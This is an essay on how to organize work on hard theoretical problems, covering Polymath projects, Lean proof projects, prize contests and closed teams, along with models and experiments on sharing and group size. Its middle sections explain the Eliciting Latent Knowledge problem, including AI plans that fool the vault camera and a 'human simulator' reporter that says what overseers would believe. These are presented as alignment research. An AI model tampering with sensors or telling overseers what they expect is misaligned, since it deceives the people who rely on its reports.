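# Small Closed Teams, Open Mass Collaboration, Proof Projects and Prizes: How to Organize Work on Hard Theoretical Problems

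## Four ways to organize the work, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Most research in mathematics and other theoretical subjects comes from one person or a small group. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pattern. Fewer than ten people, nearly all of them academics, discuss a problem at a whiteboard and solve different pieces of it. They merge their drafts, check each other's work and send the result to a journal. Since 2009 mathematicians, and later researchers in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), have tried other arrangements on hard problems. They have opened a problem to anyone, let a computer check contributions from strangers, and offered prize money. Some have kept their work private. AI agents now do some of this research, alone or in teams, and whoever runs them faces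 the same choices.

### The four arrangements

The arrangements differ in who may take part, when partial work becomes visible, who decides whether a result is right, and who gets the credit.

| | Who may take part | When partial work becomes visible | Who decides that it is right | Who gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymath project | Anyone | At once | The other participants, then journal referees | A shared pseudonym, with a public record behind it |
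| Formal proof project | Usually anyone who can use the tools | When a contributor submits a piece | A proof checker for the proofs, people for the statements | Named authors |
| Prize contest | Anyone who meets the entry terms | Usually at the end | The sponsor's judges, or an automatic score | The winners |
| Closed team | People the team selects | When the team chooses, if ever | The team itself, and outsiders only after release | The members, once they publish |

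A Polymath project is an attempt to solve a research problem in public, on blogs and wikis where anyone can post partial ideas. The format goes back to a January 2009 essay by the mathematician Tim Gowers. Nielsen reprinted long parts of it, with comments, in *Is massively collaborative mathematics possible?* Large groups can plainly share out problems that split naturally into many subtasks, so Gowers asked whether all other problems are best left to one, two or three people. He doubted this because a larger group has more chances of a lucky idea and knows more tricks and more dead ends. So he asked participants to post half-formed thoughts rather than go away for a couple of weeks to work something out alone. The polymath blog's *General polymath rules* describes the ideal comment as a "quantum of progress", posted when somebody else could take over.

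The obvious worry was that participants would lose credit for ideas they shared. Gowers thought a public, time-stamped record would instead make them afraid not to share a good idea, in case somebody else posted it first. But the record protects credit only partly. In 2017 a PhD supervisor complained on the polymath blog that two people had drawn on a project's discussion and published a paper themselves. The mathematician Terence Tao replied that the timestamps at least establish who had an idea first.

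In a formal proof project, contributors write their work in a proof assistant, a language with a program that checks each step. Most current projects use Lean. Many start from a blueprint, a human-readable plan that splits a proof into small linked lemmas, which different people can formalize separately. Bolan and colleagues had 22,028,942 statements in algebra to prove or refute and more than fifty contributors, many of them strangers to one another. Human moderators like those in Polymath could not have reviewed all that work, but Lean checks the proofs, so nobody has to trust a stranger's. Somebody still has to check that each theorem is stated correctly, because Lean will accept a valid proof of a misstated theorem.

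A prize contest is an open call that pays for the best solution or for any sufficient one, as judged by experts or a machine. Entrants usually can't see each other's work until the end, but a sponsor can change that. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas on the alignment problem described below. The terms in *Prizes for ELK proposals* let ARC respond to similar ideas from several entrants by posting the idea with attribution and a counterexample, which later entries also had to handle. This is a limited form of intermediate disclosure, a rule that makes partial solutions public while work continues.

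A closed team is a small, selected group that chooses when, if ever, to share its work. The ordinary academic collaboration is a mild case, since its members often say little until they have a draft. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a stronger case, since it made its alignment research private by default in 2018.

The size of a collaboration and its openness are separate variables. A government weapons laboratory can employ thousands of people and publish very little. Polymath14, which began with a question on Tao's blog in December 2017, was open to everybody, yet Gadgil (2019), in *Homogeneous length functions on Groups*, lists just six participants, who answered the question in six days. The project's own paper, *Homogeneous length functions on groups* (Polymath, 2018), follows the custom and gives the participants only through a link in the acknowledgements. The project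 differed from an ordinary small collaboration in how participants shared their work. Gadgil posted a computer-generated proof of a bound that fell short of an answer, another participant read it and extracted a general trick, and others turned the trick into the key lemma.

If an open crowd does better than a closed pair, the cause could be its size or its openness. The first would be a reason to recruit more people, and the second would be a reason to have the same people show their drafts earlier.

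### Statable, checkable, divisible

The problem matters at least as much as the arrangement. A problem is *statable* if somebody can state the goal exactly, *checkable* if people or machines can recognize a solution, and *divisible* if people can split the work.

*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) solved a problem with all three properties. A Turing machine is an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a short table of rules. Some halt and others run forever. The fifth Busy Beaver value, S(5), is the largest number of steps that any five-state, two-symbol machine takes before halting when it starts on a blank tape. That definition is already nearly a formal statement. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found such a machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, and the open question was whether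 any other runs longer before halting.

The work divides well because it consists of deciding, for each of 181,385,789 machines, whether it halts. Members of an open online group wrote programs that decided whole families of machines at a time, leaving 13 machines that needed individual proofs. The complete proof is in Coq, another proof assistant. A reader who trusts Coq has to inspect only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions.

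Even when a problem is checkable, some proposed solutions can't be checked in practice. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev published a program that by his count left only 43 machines undecided, but it was about 6,000 lines of undocumented Pascal, and Blanchard and colleagues call its results difficult to confirm. In 2008 Joachim Hertel claimed to have reduced the number of undecided machines to 100. As far as Blanchard and colleagues know, he released neither his code nor the 900 manual proofs behind that figure.

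A problem can also have some of these properties without the others. The problems Gowers had in mind are statable and checkable but do not divide naturally into subtasks. Other problems have no exact criterion for a solution but are *outcome-gradable*, meaning that attempts can be ranked by an automatic score. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. ELK does not clearly have any of the three properties.

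### The SmartVault

ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) posed the problem using an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that guards a diamond. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a clever thief, so an AI operates it for them.

The core of this AI is the *predictor*, a model trained to predict future camera footage from current footage and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and a search procedure looks for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Many of those action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the footage would still look good.

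To predict that footage correctly, though, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its computation. This representation is the latent knowledge, and if people could access it, they could find out whether the diamond is still in the room. Extra cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might find a plan that defeats every camera. They also regard a world in which people keep adding sensors to guard against their own AI as dangerous and unstable.

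They therefore add a *reporter*, a second output attached to the predictor's internal computation, and train it to answer questions in ordinary language. The natural training data are easy cases, in which a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering is obvious, and a human can label every answer with confidence. They hope the reporter will keep answering honestly in cases that no human can follow.

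Two quite different reporters would pass this training. The report assumes that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which links show what depends on what. The *direct translator* reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human ones. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, for example, the translator scans those points for the diamond and answers "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The *human simulator* ignores most of the predictor's variables and uses the footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

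The training data can't separate the two reporters. Let *v* be the footage, *a* the actions, *q* a question and *z* the predictor's internal state. The human labeller answers *h(v, a, q)*. The simulator computes the same function, so it matches the labels everywhere. The translator computes a different function, *t(z, q)*, but the training set contains only cases that the labeller understood correctly, and in all of those *t(z, q) = h(v, a, q)*. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only where the footage would fool a person. In such a case, if the diamond is gone and the question is whether it is still there, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes".

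Mistakes in the labels make things worse, because the simulator reproduces them, while training penalizes the translator for correct answers. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a language model is trained on lists of right and wrong answers. If the "right" list mistakenly includes one false answer, the rule "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, but "say what the questioner thinks is true" still does.

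### Proposal and counterexample

ARC works on ELK through a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, including how the predictor works inside. The builder says which reporter the strategy should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's story is inconsistent. If the argument succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy.

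Training on easy questions was one such proposal, and the human simulator was the counterexample to it. In a better proposal, a human operator runs the vault, tries to fool the human observers, and labels the results herself. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong and is penalized in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that checks all hundred flaws. It does as well in training as the translator but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows.

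The builder can try to close that gap with AI assistants that teach people new science. The breaker answers that gradient descent (training by small repeated adjustments that reduce the loss) may pick up some knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. With a realistic amount of computation, the predictor would then stay ahead of its overseers.

Other proposals penalize the bad reporter for its structure instead of changing the data. A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity favors the translator until the predictor becomes so large and strange that translating it is more complex than imitating a person. Penalties on computing time face a similar objection, although Christiano and colleagues are less sure of it and leave open that a clever dataset could make the idea work.

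These stories only have to be possible. The Bayes net is a simplification, as they acknowledge, but a predictor *could* work that way, and for them that is enough to reject a strategy. They give two reasons for such a harsh standard. Methods that work on human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to invent replacements. Worst cases are also quick to study, since a researcher can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one. But this standard can rule out a method that would have worked on every AI anybody actually builds. They find it plausible at first sight that the baseline, training on easy questions, generalizes to honest answers. A researcher who expects that to happen, or who expects weaker AIs to help solve the problem before it becomes serious, can accept every counterexample and still doubt that the worst case deserves the effort.

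### No theorem to prove and no score to raise

Part of the goal has a fairly exact form. The new model should take about as much compute to train as the original, run about as fast and predict about as well. But it must also never give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another, and Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge. They list signs of it instead, such as a feature of the model's computation that tracks the fact in question and lowers the model's loss *because* it does. They don't claim that the signs are necessary, and they concede that the signs may not be sufficient. They are betting that the lack of a definition won't matter for some time, because the counterexamples so far are blatant. In these, the predictor foresees the swap, but the reporter answers that the diamond is safe. The bet seems reasonable for rejecting proposals but helps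 much less in accepting one, and without a definition of knowledge, the goal can't be stated as a theorem in Lean.

Scoring has a different problem. The natural score is the training loss, which is the same for the honest reporter and the dishonest one. The two would differ only in cases where people don't know the right answer, so nobody can label those cases. Later researchers built small settings in which the experimenter knows the truth and the model's overseer does not. A good result there is evidence about that setting but doesn't settle the worst case.

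ELK does not divide cleanly either. Christiano and colleagues tentatively see two difficulties: matching the AI's concepts to human ones (*ontology identification*), and dealing with a predictor that has learned to run optimization processes of its own. They distrust research that assumes one of these away to work on the other, because the hard part may be left out of both, and they could not say whether ontology identification was 50% or 5% of what remained. Many people can still propose strategies in parallel, which increases the number of attempts but doesn't give anyone a lemma to finish and hand over.

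A single counterexample is enough to reject a strategy in this game, but survival shows only that the breakers who tried haven't found one. The Alignment Research Center's contest had the same limitation. To win a prize, an entrant needed a strategy that handled every counterexample described so far, so that the breaker would have to come up with a new one. The center decided at its own discretion whether an entry had done so, and it warned entrants that the rules of the game "aren't fully precise".

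## What theoretical models say about sharing, group size and competition

A small calculation separates the benefit of having more people from the benefit of sharing ideas. Suppose that a solution needs four insights, and that each of 200 people independently finds each insight with probability 0.1. A person working alone finds all four with probability 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If the 200 work separately, at least one of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)²⁰⁰, or about 2%. If they share every idea, each insight needs to be found by only one of them. The chance that all 200 miss a given insight is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion, so the group is almost certain to succeed.

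Both cases have the same 200 people, so sharing makes the whole difference. But they don't have to share with everybody. They could split into teams whose members tell each other everything and tell outsiders nothing:

| How the 200 people work | Chance that somebody assembles all four insights |
|---|---|
| 200 individuals | 2% |
| 100 pairs | 12% |
| 40 teams of five | 68% |
| 20 teams of ten | 98% |
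| One group of 200 | Almost 100% |

Twenty closed teams of ten together succeed 98% of the time, as does a single closed team of 50, and both do nearly as well as one open project. One team of ten on its own succeeds only 18% of the time. On these assumptions, a sponsor should want a fair number of people to pool their ideas, but has little reason to care whether they do it in public.

Assuming independence is optimistic, since people with the same training tend to try the same things. If the 200 have only as much variety as 10 independent searchers, full sharing gives (1 − 0.9¹⁰)⁴, or about 18%. Copies of one AI model are an extreme case. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that two diverse agents matched or beat 16 identical ones.

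The model also assumes that everyone is equally able, which favors sharing. If 10 of the 200 people each find any given insight with probability 0.5, and the other 190 with probability just under 0.08, the average is still 0.1, but the chance that somebody working alone finds all four rises from 2% to about 48%. A few very able people can do without most of the sharing. It therefore matters a good deal whether a sponsor recruits for ability or for variety.

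### Ability against variety

Hong and Page simulated teams of problem solvers in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). A team drawn at random from a diverse pool outperformed a team of the best individual performers. They attributed this to the best performers' tendency to resemble one another.

Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) reran the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. It has 2,000 points in a circle, each with a random height from 1 to 100 representing the quality of an answer. A problem solver is an ordered list of three different numbers from 1 to 12, such as (12, 4, 5). This solver checks the point 12 steps ahead and moves there if it is higher, then does the same with 4 and 5, and repeats the cycle until none of the three numbers leads to a higher point. Team members take turns,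 each starting where the previous one got stuck. Over 1,000 landscapes, teams of nine random solvers reached an average height of 94.82, compared with 92.53 for teams of the nine best solvers, and the random team did better 97.6% of the time. On one landscape, all nine of the best solvers used both 4 and 12, so the others could add little to what the first one found.

Hong and Page also offered a theorem, to which the mathematician Abigail Thompson gave a counterexample in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). The theorem assumes that whenever one solver is stuck below the highest point, another will move, but that move may be to a point of the same height. Her counterexample has four points, with heights 1, 2, 2 and 3. Three solvers who start at one of the points of height 2 can move back and forth between those two points forever and never reach the highest one.

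Ruling out ties repairs the theorem, but the repaired version adds little to its assumptions. No solver always finds the best solution alone, the whole pool together always does, and extra copies of a solver add nothing. With a pool of six solvers, for example, the theorem compares two groups of fifty. One is fifty random draws from the pool, which almost certainly include all six solvers. The other is the best fifty of perhaps 10,000 draws, which are almost certainly all copies of the single best solver. The random group does better, but this doesn't help an employer decide whom to hire, because an employer can't hire copies of one applicant.

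The simulation doesn't depend on the theorem, and the dispute over it is more evenly balanced. Thompson reproduced the result but credited it to randomness, which often improves algorithms. When she built teams to score as high as possible on Hong and Page's measure of diversity, they did worse than the median random team. Grim and colleagues reply that the measure is poor because it treats (1, 2, 3) and (3, 1, 2) as completely different, although both solvers try the same three step lengths. Teams built to cover as many different step lengths as possible clearly beat the random teams. Coverage seems the better explanation, and it fits the four-insight example, where people who think alike count as fewer searchers.

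Grim and colleagues also found conditions under which teams of top performers beat random teams. On a random landscape, success on one problem does not predict success on the next, so the top performers are just lucky. When neighboring points had similar heights, skill carried over between landscapes, and beyond a modest degree of smoothness the team of top performers scored slightly higher (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random teams regained the lead when the pool of possible methods grew, and larger team sizes also favored them. Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022), in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, conclude from their own replication that these models give no reliable evidence of when diversity beats ability. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) derives an "ability trumps diversity" theorem from revised assumptions.

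Mathematical skill carries over from one problem to the next, which favors picking the most able people. But people can also bring a huge range of methods to a hard problem, which favors variety. The simulations don't show which matters more in a real field, but they do give a reason to value a tenth excellent person less if that person works exactly like the other nine.

### Credit and the neglected approach

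The models so far assume that everybody searches for everything at once. Real researchers pick an approach and may spend years on it, and if they all pick the most promising one, the others go untried. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all agree that X-ray crystallography is more likely to reveal it than guesswork with toy models, so they all use crystallography. If only guesswork would have succeeded, they never find the structure.

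In his simplest version, a method with *n* people on it succeeds with probability *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), where *p* is the most the method can offer and *k* measures how quickly effort pays off. The first few workers add the most. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both succeed, so the community's chance is the sum of the two. With *N* people in all, the best number to put on method 1 is

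*n* = (*kN* + ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₂) / 2*k*

In an example with 100 chemists, the ceilings are 50% for crystallography and 30% for guesswork, and *k* = 0.1. If everybody chooses crystallography, they succeed 50% of the time. The best split puts 53 on crystallography and 47 on guesswork, which raises the success rate to 79.5%.

A prize can lead some chemists to choose the worse method without anyone ordering them to. Suppose that whoever finds the structure wins the prize, and that everyone on the successful method is equally likely to be that person. Each chemist's chance of winning is then the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crowding makes a method less attractive. People switch until nobody gains by switching, which happens near *p*₁*N*/(*p*₁ + *p*₂) on method 1. In this example, 63 chemists use method 1 and 37 use the worse method, compared with the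 planner's 47, and the community succeeds 79.2% of the time. Chemists competing for the prize do almost as well as a perfect planner could, and much better than chemists who each just choose the best method.

Michael Strevens developed the argument in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003). The priority rule gives the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. Strevens treats it as a way to spread researchers across research programs, well suited to cases where a second success adds little to the first. Open problems in mathematics are often like this. Rubin and Schneider object in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery* (2020) that the rule can put some researchers at a disadvantage because of the way news of discoveries spreads. A Polymath project weakens the rule's incentive by publishing under a shared pseudonym, although its timestamps still show who took up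 a neglected idea.

Kitcher's optimistic result can fail when an approach needs a critical mass of researchers. One person who switches to it from the popular method then achieves almost nothing, so nobody switches, and the problem is worse in a larger community. His remedy is a laboratory director who changes direction and brings the students along. A small team can also provide the critical mass for an unpopular approach to a theoretical problem, and it doesn't have to work in secret.

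### How much to tell each other

Kitcher's chemists know the prospects of each method. In simulations that Kevin Zollman published in 2007 and 2010, researchers have to learn those prospects from noisy results, and too much communication can mislead them. The researchers could be doctors, for example, choosing between an old treatment that works half the time and a new one that works with probability 0.501. The doctors know only that the new treatment's success rate is either 0.501 or 0.499. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the treatment she thinks is better, then updates her opinion by Bayes's rule, using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to.

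The old treatment's success rate is already known, so only doctors using the new one produce information. If they all drop it, learning stops for good. The new treatment succeeds on average in 501 of 1,000 patients, but luck typically moves the count by about 16 in either direction. If every doctor sees every result, an unlucky run can lead all of them to abandon the better treatment. If the doctors form a ring and each hears from only two neighbors, fewer of them see the unlucky results, and someone is more likely to keep using the new treatment. Zollman found that sparse networks learned more slowly but reached the right answer more often.

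*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) covers a much wider range of settings. With ten agents and 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage was under two percentage points when the better option succeeded with probability 0.51, and it disappeared at 0.525. With 100 agents and the original probability of 0.501, fully connected groups were right 99.12% of the time and rings 100%, but rings took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for fully connected groups. Sparse communication helped noticeably only when the group was small, each batch of data was small and the two options were almost equally good.

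Research on ELK could well fall in that narrow region, since few people work on it and they have little evidence for ranking the approaches. But Rosenstock and colleagues find it strange to respond to a shortage of data by hiding data. Researchers who are stubborn, or who deliberately try the less popular option, can keep that option in use while everybody still sees all the results. In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, agents who explored a lot on their own did better when fully connected. Zollman's doctors also exchange results about two fixed options and never combine ideas, whereas in the four-insight example all the benefit of sharing came from combining different people's insights.

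Sharing verdicts without the reasons behind them is riskier than sharing both. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) describes a standard model in which people each draw three marbles from a bag and announce in turn whether they think most of the marbles in the bag are red or blue. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red". The first of them must have drawn at least two red marbles, which at least cancels your draw, so you say "red" too. Everyone after you reasons similarly, and a large group can settle on the wrong color even though most of the marbles they drew were the right one. This couldn't happen if people showed their marbles. A Polymath comment that explains why an approach fails is closer to showing the marbles than a remark that the experts have given up on it.

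Partial separation may also work. In simulations, Gomez and Lazer (2019, *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*) found that grouping people with similar knowledge did best in the long run, because it kept the whole network diverse. When people differed in ability instead, mixing them did better at every stage. Keeping groups apart generally causes delay. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that mechanisms that preserve variety can also stop a community from agreeing promptly on a theory that works.

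### More entrants, less effort

Entrants in a prize contest usually don't pool their work, so the sponsor relies on having many of them. In Christian Terwiesch and Yi Xu's 2008 model, each extra entrant lowers the others' chances of winning, so they put in less effort. But the sponsor needs only one good entry, and the best of many entries tends to be better than the best of a few.

If the quality of entries follows a normal distribution, the expected best of 10 is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 200 is about 2.75. Going from 10 entrants to 200 therefore raises the expected best as long as the loss of effort lowers the average entry by less than about 1.2 standard deviations. Going from 200 to 1,000 adds only about another half a standard deviation. These figures also assume that entries are independent. If three quarters of the variance in quality comes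 from factors that all entrants share, the expected best of 200 drops to about 1.4, slightly worse than the best of 10 independent entries.

A contest also rewards complete entries. If one entrant has two of the four insights and another has the remaining two, neither has a solution. Letting people build on earlier attempts avoids this but can lead everyone to the same approach. In *The Interaction Tax* (2026), AI agents' proposals converged once they exchanged full solutions. *Comparing Groups of Independent Solvers and Transmission Chains* (Yahosseini and Moussaïd, 2020) compared the best of several independent attempts with a chain of people who each improved on the last person's solution. Which method did better depended on the solvers' skill and the complexity of the problem. The Alignment Research Center's rule of posting recurring ideas together with counterexamples is a compromise,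 since entrants still work separately but can see some of each other's ideas.

### Recognizing a right idea

In every calculation so far, people can always recognize a good idea. Kitcher explicitly assumes that any answer a method delivers is recognizably right or wrong. Hong and Page's solvers make no errors in reading the height of each point they check. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) makes a related criticism of their theorem, that it requires an effective way to combine the members' answers but doesn't specify what makes one effective.

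Suppose the 200 people share everything but recognize each right idea only half the time. Somebody will almost certainly find each of the four insights, but the group keeps all four with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Recruiting another thousand people wouldn't help, because the group already finds the insights and then fails to recognize some of them.

The 6% figure assumes that everyone makes the same mistakes. About 20 of the 200 people find each insight, and if each had an independent 50% chance of convincing the group, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The 6% therefore applies to a group with a shared blind spot, or to a single judge who rejects an idea no matter how many people bring it. Real groups fall somewhere between these two cases. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found a process loss (the group's shortfall relative to its best member) of 46–51% when only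 one member of an AI group started with the right answer.

A contest with an unreliable judge has the same weakness. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, the top-scoring entry out of 200 is on average only about 1.4 standard deviations better than the mean. A perfect judge would, on average, pick a better entry from only 10. *The more the merrier?* likewise concludes that large groups may not be preferable on complex problems whose right answers are hard to demonstrate. The priority rule can make this problem worse. Romero's *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that Kitcher's and Strevens's case for the rule rests on an unstated assumption that findings will replicate, and that the rule discourages people from checking whether they do.

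A crowd therefore helps only if its contributions can be checked. Proof assistants can check finished proofs, but they help much less with a vague suggestion that some lemma might be worth proving. ELK has no test that certifies a good strategy, so extra proposers add little unless the judging also improves.

The example also leaves out the time spent reading. If 200 people all read one another's notes, they have 39,800 sets to read in total, compared with 1,800 if they split into 20 teams of ten and read only their teammates' notes. Even if the reading halved each person's chance of finding an insight, a group of 200 independent searchers would still almost certainly succeed, but the chance of success for a group of 10 would fall from 18% to under 3%.

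People may also keep ideas to themselves for fear of losing credit, or leave the searching to others. Zollman describes exploration as a public good, since the explorer bears the burden and the whole group benefits. In the example with 200 independent searchers, the insights are fairly easy to find, so the group still succeeds about 56% of the time even if only one finder in ten posts what they found. If each person instead finds each insight with probability 0.01, the group succeeds 56% of the time with full sharing, but only about 0.1% of the time if one finder in ten posts.

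## Controlled experiments with people

Experiments can measure how hard people work when others can copy them and how readily people copy, both of which theoretical models have to assume. The experiment closest to a choice between open and closed research is a field experiment reported in *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015). Boudreau and Lakhani ran it on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to write the best-scoring code.

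### One problem under three disclosure rules

The problem came from researchers at Harvard Medical School, who wanted a program that could identify the gene segments making up a genetic sequence. The platform ran each entry on 100,000 sequences and scored its speed and accuracy automatically. Boudreau and Lakhani used past performance to rank the 733 people who signed up, then went down the list three people at a time, randomly assigning one to each of three groups. Each group had two weeks and $2,000 in prizes.

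Under *final disclosure*, entrants could see one another's scores but not one another's code. Under *intermediate disclosure*, anyone in the group could open and reuse a program as soon as its author submitted it. Half of this group's prize money went to the top five entrants and half to the people they credited for code they reused. The third group kept its code closed for a week and then opened all of it.

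| | Final disclosure | Closed, then open | Intermediate disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted an entry | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Entries | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Times somebody opened another person's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |

Openness reduced effort. Fewer people entered, and they submitted an average of three entries each, compared with about seven under final disclosure. They also reported working fewer hours (10.0 versus 14.1), although only 60% answered that question. Yet the open group produced the best program. Thirty of its 33 entrants looked at other people's code, opening an average of 34 programs each. Their scores tended to rise together and stay close to the best so far, while scores in the closed group were scattered and often fell from one attempt to the next.

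Boudreau and Lakhani call this a trade-off between incentives and reuse. They also argue that openness narrows the search. Three experts with PhDs recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used, and each combination of techniques counted as one approach. The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed one. But it also had fewer entrants, and all three groups tried about 0.58 approaches per entrant. Better evidence of convergence is that two entries drawn at random from the open group used the same approach about 15% of the time, compared with 10% in the closed group.

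The result on effort is much firmer than the result on the best score. Hundreds of people decided separately whether to enter, but each rule had only one contest and so only one best score. In an open contest, a single excellent program can also raise the scores of everyone who copies it. If the rules made no difference, the three best scores would still fall in the order closed, mixed, open one time in six. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against generalizing from the open group's higher score.

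Boudreau and Lakhani suggest intermediate disclosure for problems where people already know a good approach, and final disclosure where wide experimentation is valuable. ELK looks more like the second case. The number of entrants matters too. Boudreau and Lakhani describe even the open group's 99 entries as very high compared with the attention that similar genomics problems usually get. A contest that starts with 319 entries can lose two thirds of them and still have enough, but a contest with ten serious entries probably can't.

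### How often to look at each other's work

Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, tested a compromise between the open and closed rules. They gave groups of three people a map of 25 cities and asked each person to find the shortest route that visits every city and returns to the start. The problem has many local optima, which are routes that no small change can improve but that aren't the shortest. Each person tried a map 17 times, in rounds of up to 50 seconds. In some groups, members saw one another's previous routes every round, in some every third round and in some never.

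Groups in constant contact found the shortest route in 33.3% of trials, compared with 48.3% for groups with intermittent contact and 44.1% for groups without contact. They seem to have done worse because they explored less. They tried an average of 21 different routes per map, while groups with intermittent contact tried 27 or 28 and groups without contact tried 30 or 31.

By a rough estimate, three people in constant contact did about as well as two who never communicated would have. Groups of three people who each worked alone succeeded 44.1% of the time. If each person had the same independent chance of success, that chance was about 18%, and two such people would succeed about 32% of the time.

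Contact improved the average route because people with poor routes could copy better ones, and intermittent contact kept this benefit. For an open problem, though, the best answer matters most, and the difference between the best routes found with intermittent contact and with none was too small to be statistically reliable. The evidence is firmer that the best route was worse under constant contact than under either alternative.

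Intermittent contact helped in one way beyond copying. After working apart, even the person with the best route in the group tended to improve it after seeing the others' routes, which were worse overall but contained correct sections that the best route lacked. This benefit depended on people having explored while apart. When the software let them reload their best earlier route with one click, they explored less, and all three arrangements found the shortest route 38% or 39% of the time.

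Constant visibility gave the best score on TopCoder and the worst results on the city maps. Chance could explain this, since TopCoder had only one contest per rule. Another possible reason is that the programmers could look at any time but did about four fifths of their looking in the first week, so in the second week they mostly worked from what they had already seen. The people with the maps saw a new set of routes every 50 seconds.

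Who sees whose work may matter as well as how often they see it. *Collaborative learning in networks* (Mason and Watts, 2012) reports 256 web-based experiments in which groups of 16 people searched a landscape for high payoffs and learned what their neighbors in a network had found. Networks that spread information quickly did better than slow ones, even though researchers expected that kind of landscape to favor slow networks. By contrast, slow networks do better in Zollman's model of doctors choosing between treatments. Groups with slow networks also found better solutions in every trial in *Impact of network structure on collective learning* (Brackbill and Centola, 2020), which used 16 data science competitions.

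One explanation is that the problems differed. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups* (Mason, Jones and Goldstone, 2008), people guessed numbers and saw their neighbors' guesses and scores. Networks of local cliques did better on problems that needed broad exploration, while networks with more long-range links did better on problems that needed less exploration. This explanation fits the data science competitions but doesn't easily account for why fast networks did better on Mason and Watts's landscape.

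The way people copy could explain both results. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016) reproduced them in simulation by changing only the rule people used to learn from one another. In a more recent simulation, *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), the best network also depended on whether members copied finished solutions or worked on them together. An organizer who knows only that a problem is hard therefore can't tell from these experiments which network is best.

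### Groups against the same people working alone

Other experiments test whether people should work as a group at all. A fair test compares a group with the same number of people working separately, since the best of three answers is usually better than a single answer even if the three people never meet. Psychologists call these separate workers a *nominal group*.

Almaatouq, Alsobay, Yin and Watts used this comparison in *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), an experiment with 1,200 participants. The task was to assign students to rooms so that the total score was as high as possible without breaking any constraints. The experimenters made it more complex by adding students, rooms and constraints. Groups of three who communicated by text chat were more efficient than the most efficient person in a nominal group on complex versions of the task, but not on simple ones.

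Almaatouq explained to MIT Sloan that "efficient" here relates the quality of a result to the time it took. The groups gained mainly in speed, and the highest-scoring individuals still found better solutions than the groups did. Speed helps a manager with a deadline, but for an unsolved problem the quality of the best solution matters more. For such problems, the experiment gives no reason to prefer a group to its best member.

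The largest extension is *The Task Space*, which covers 20 tasks at three levels of complexity. Its 1,231 participants worked alone or in groups of three or six. Groups beat a randomly chosen member of a nominal group (the same number of people working alone) in 93% of the conditions, but beat its best member in only 26%. The advantage over a typical individual again grew with complexity on room assignment, but shrank with complexity in a game of Whac-a-Mole.

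Some studies found that groups did worse when tasks were more complex. In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) gave 85 people the room assignment task and had the groups talk by video instead of text. Groups scored 100% on the easy version and 90% on the hard version, while individuals scored 94% on both.

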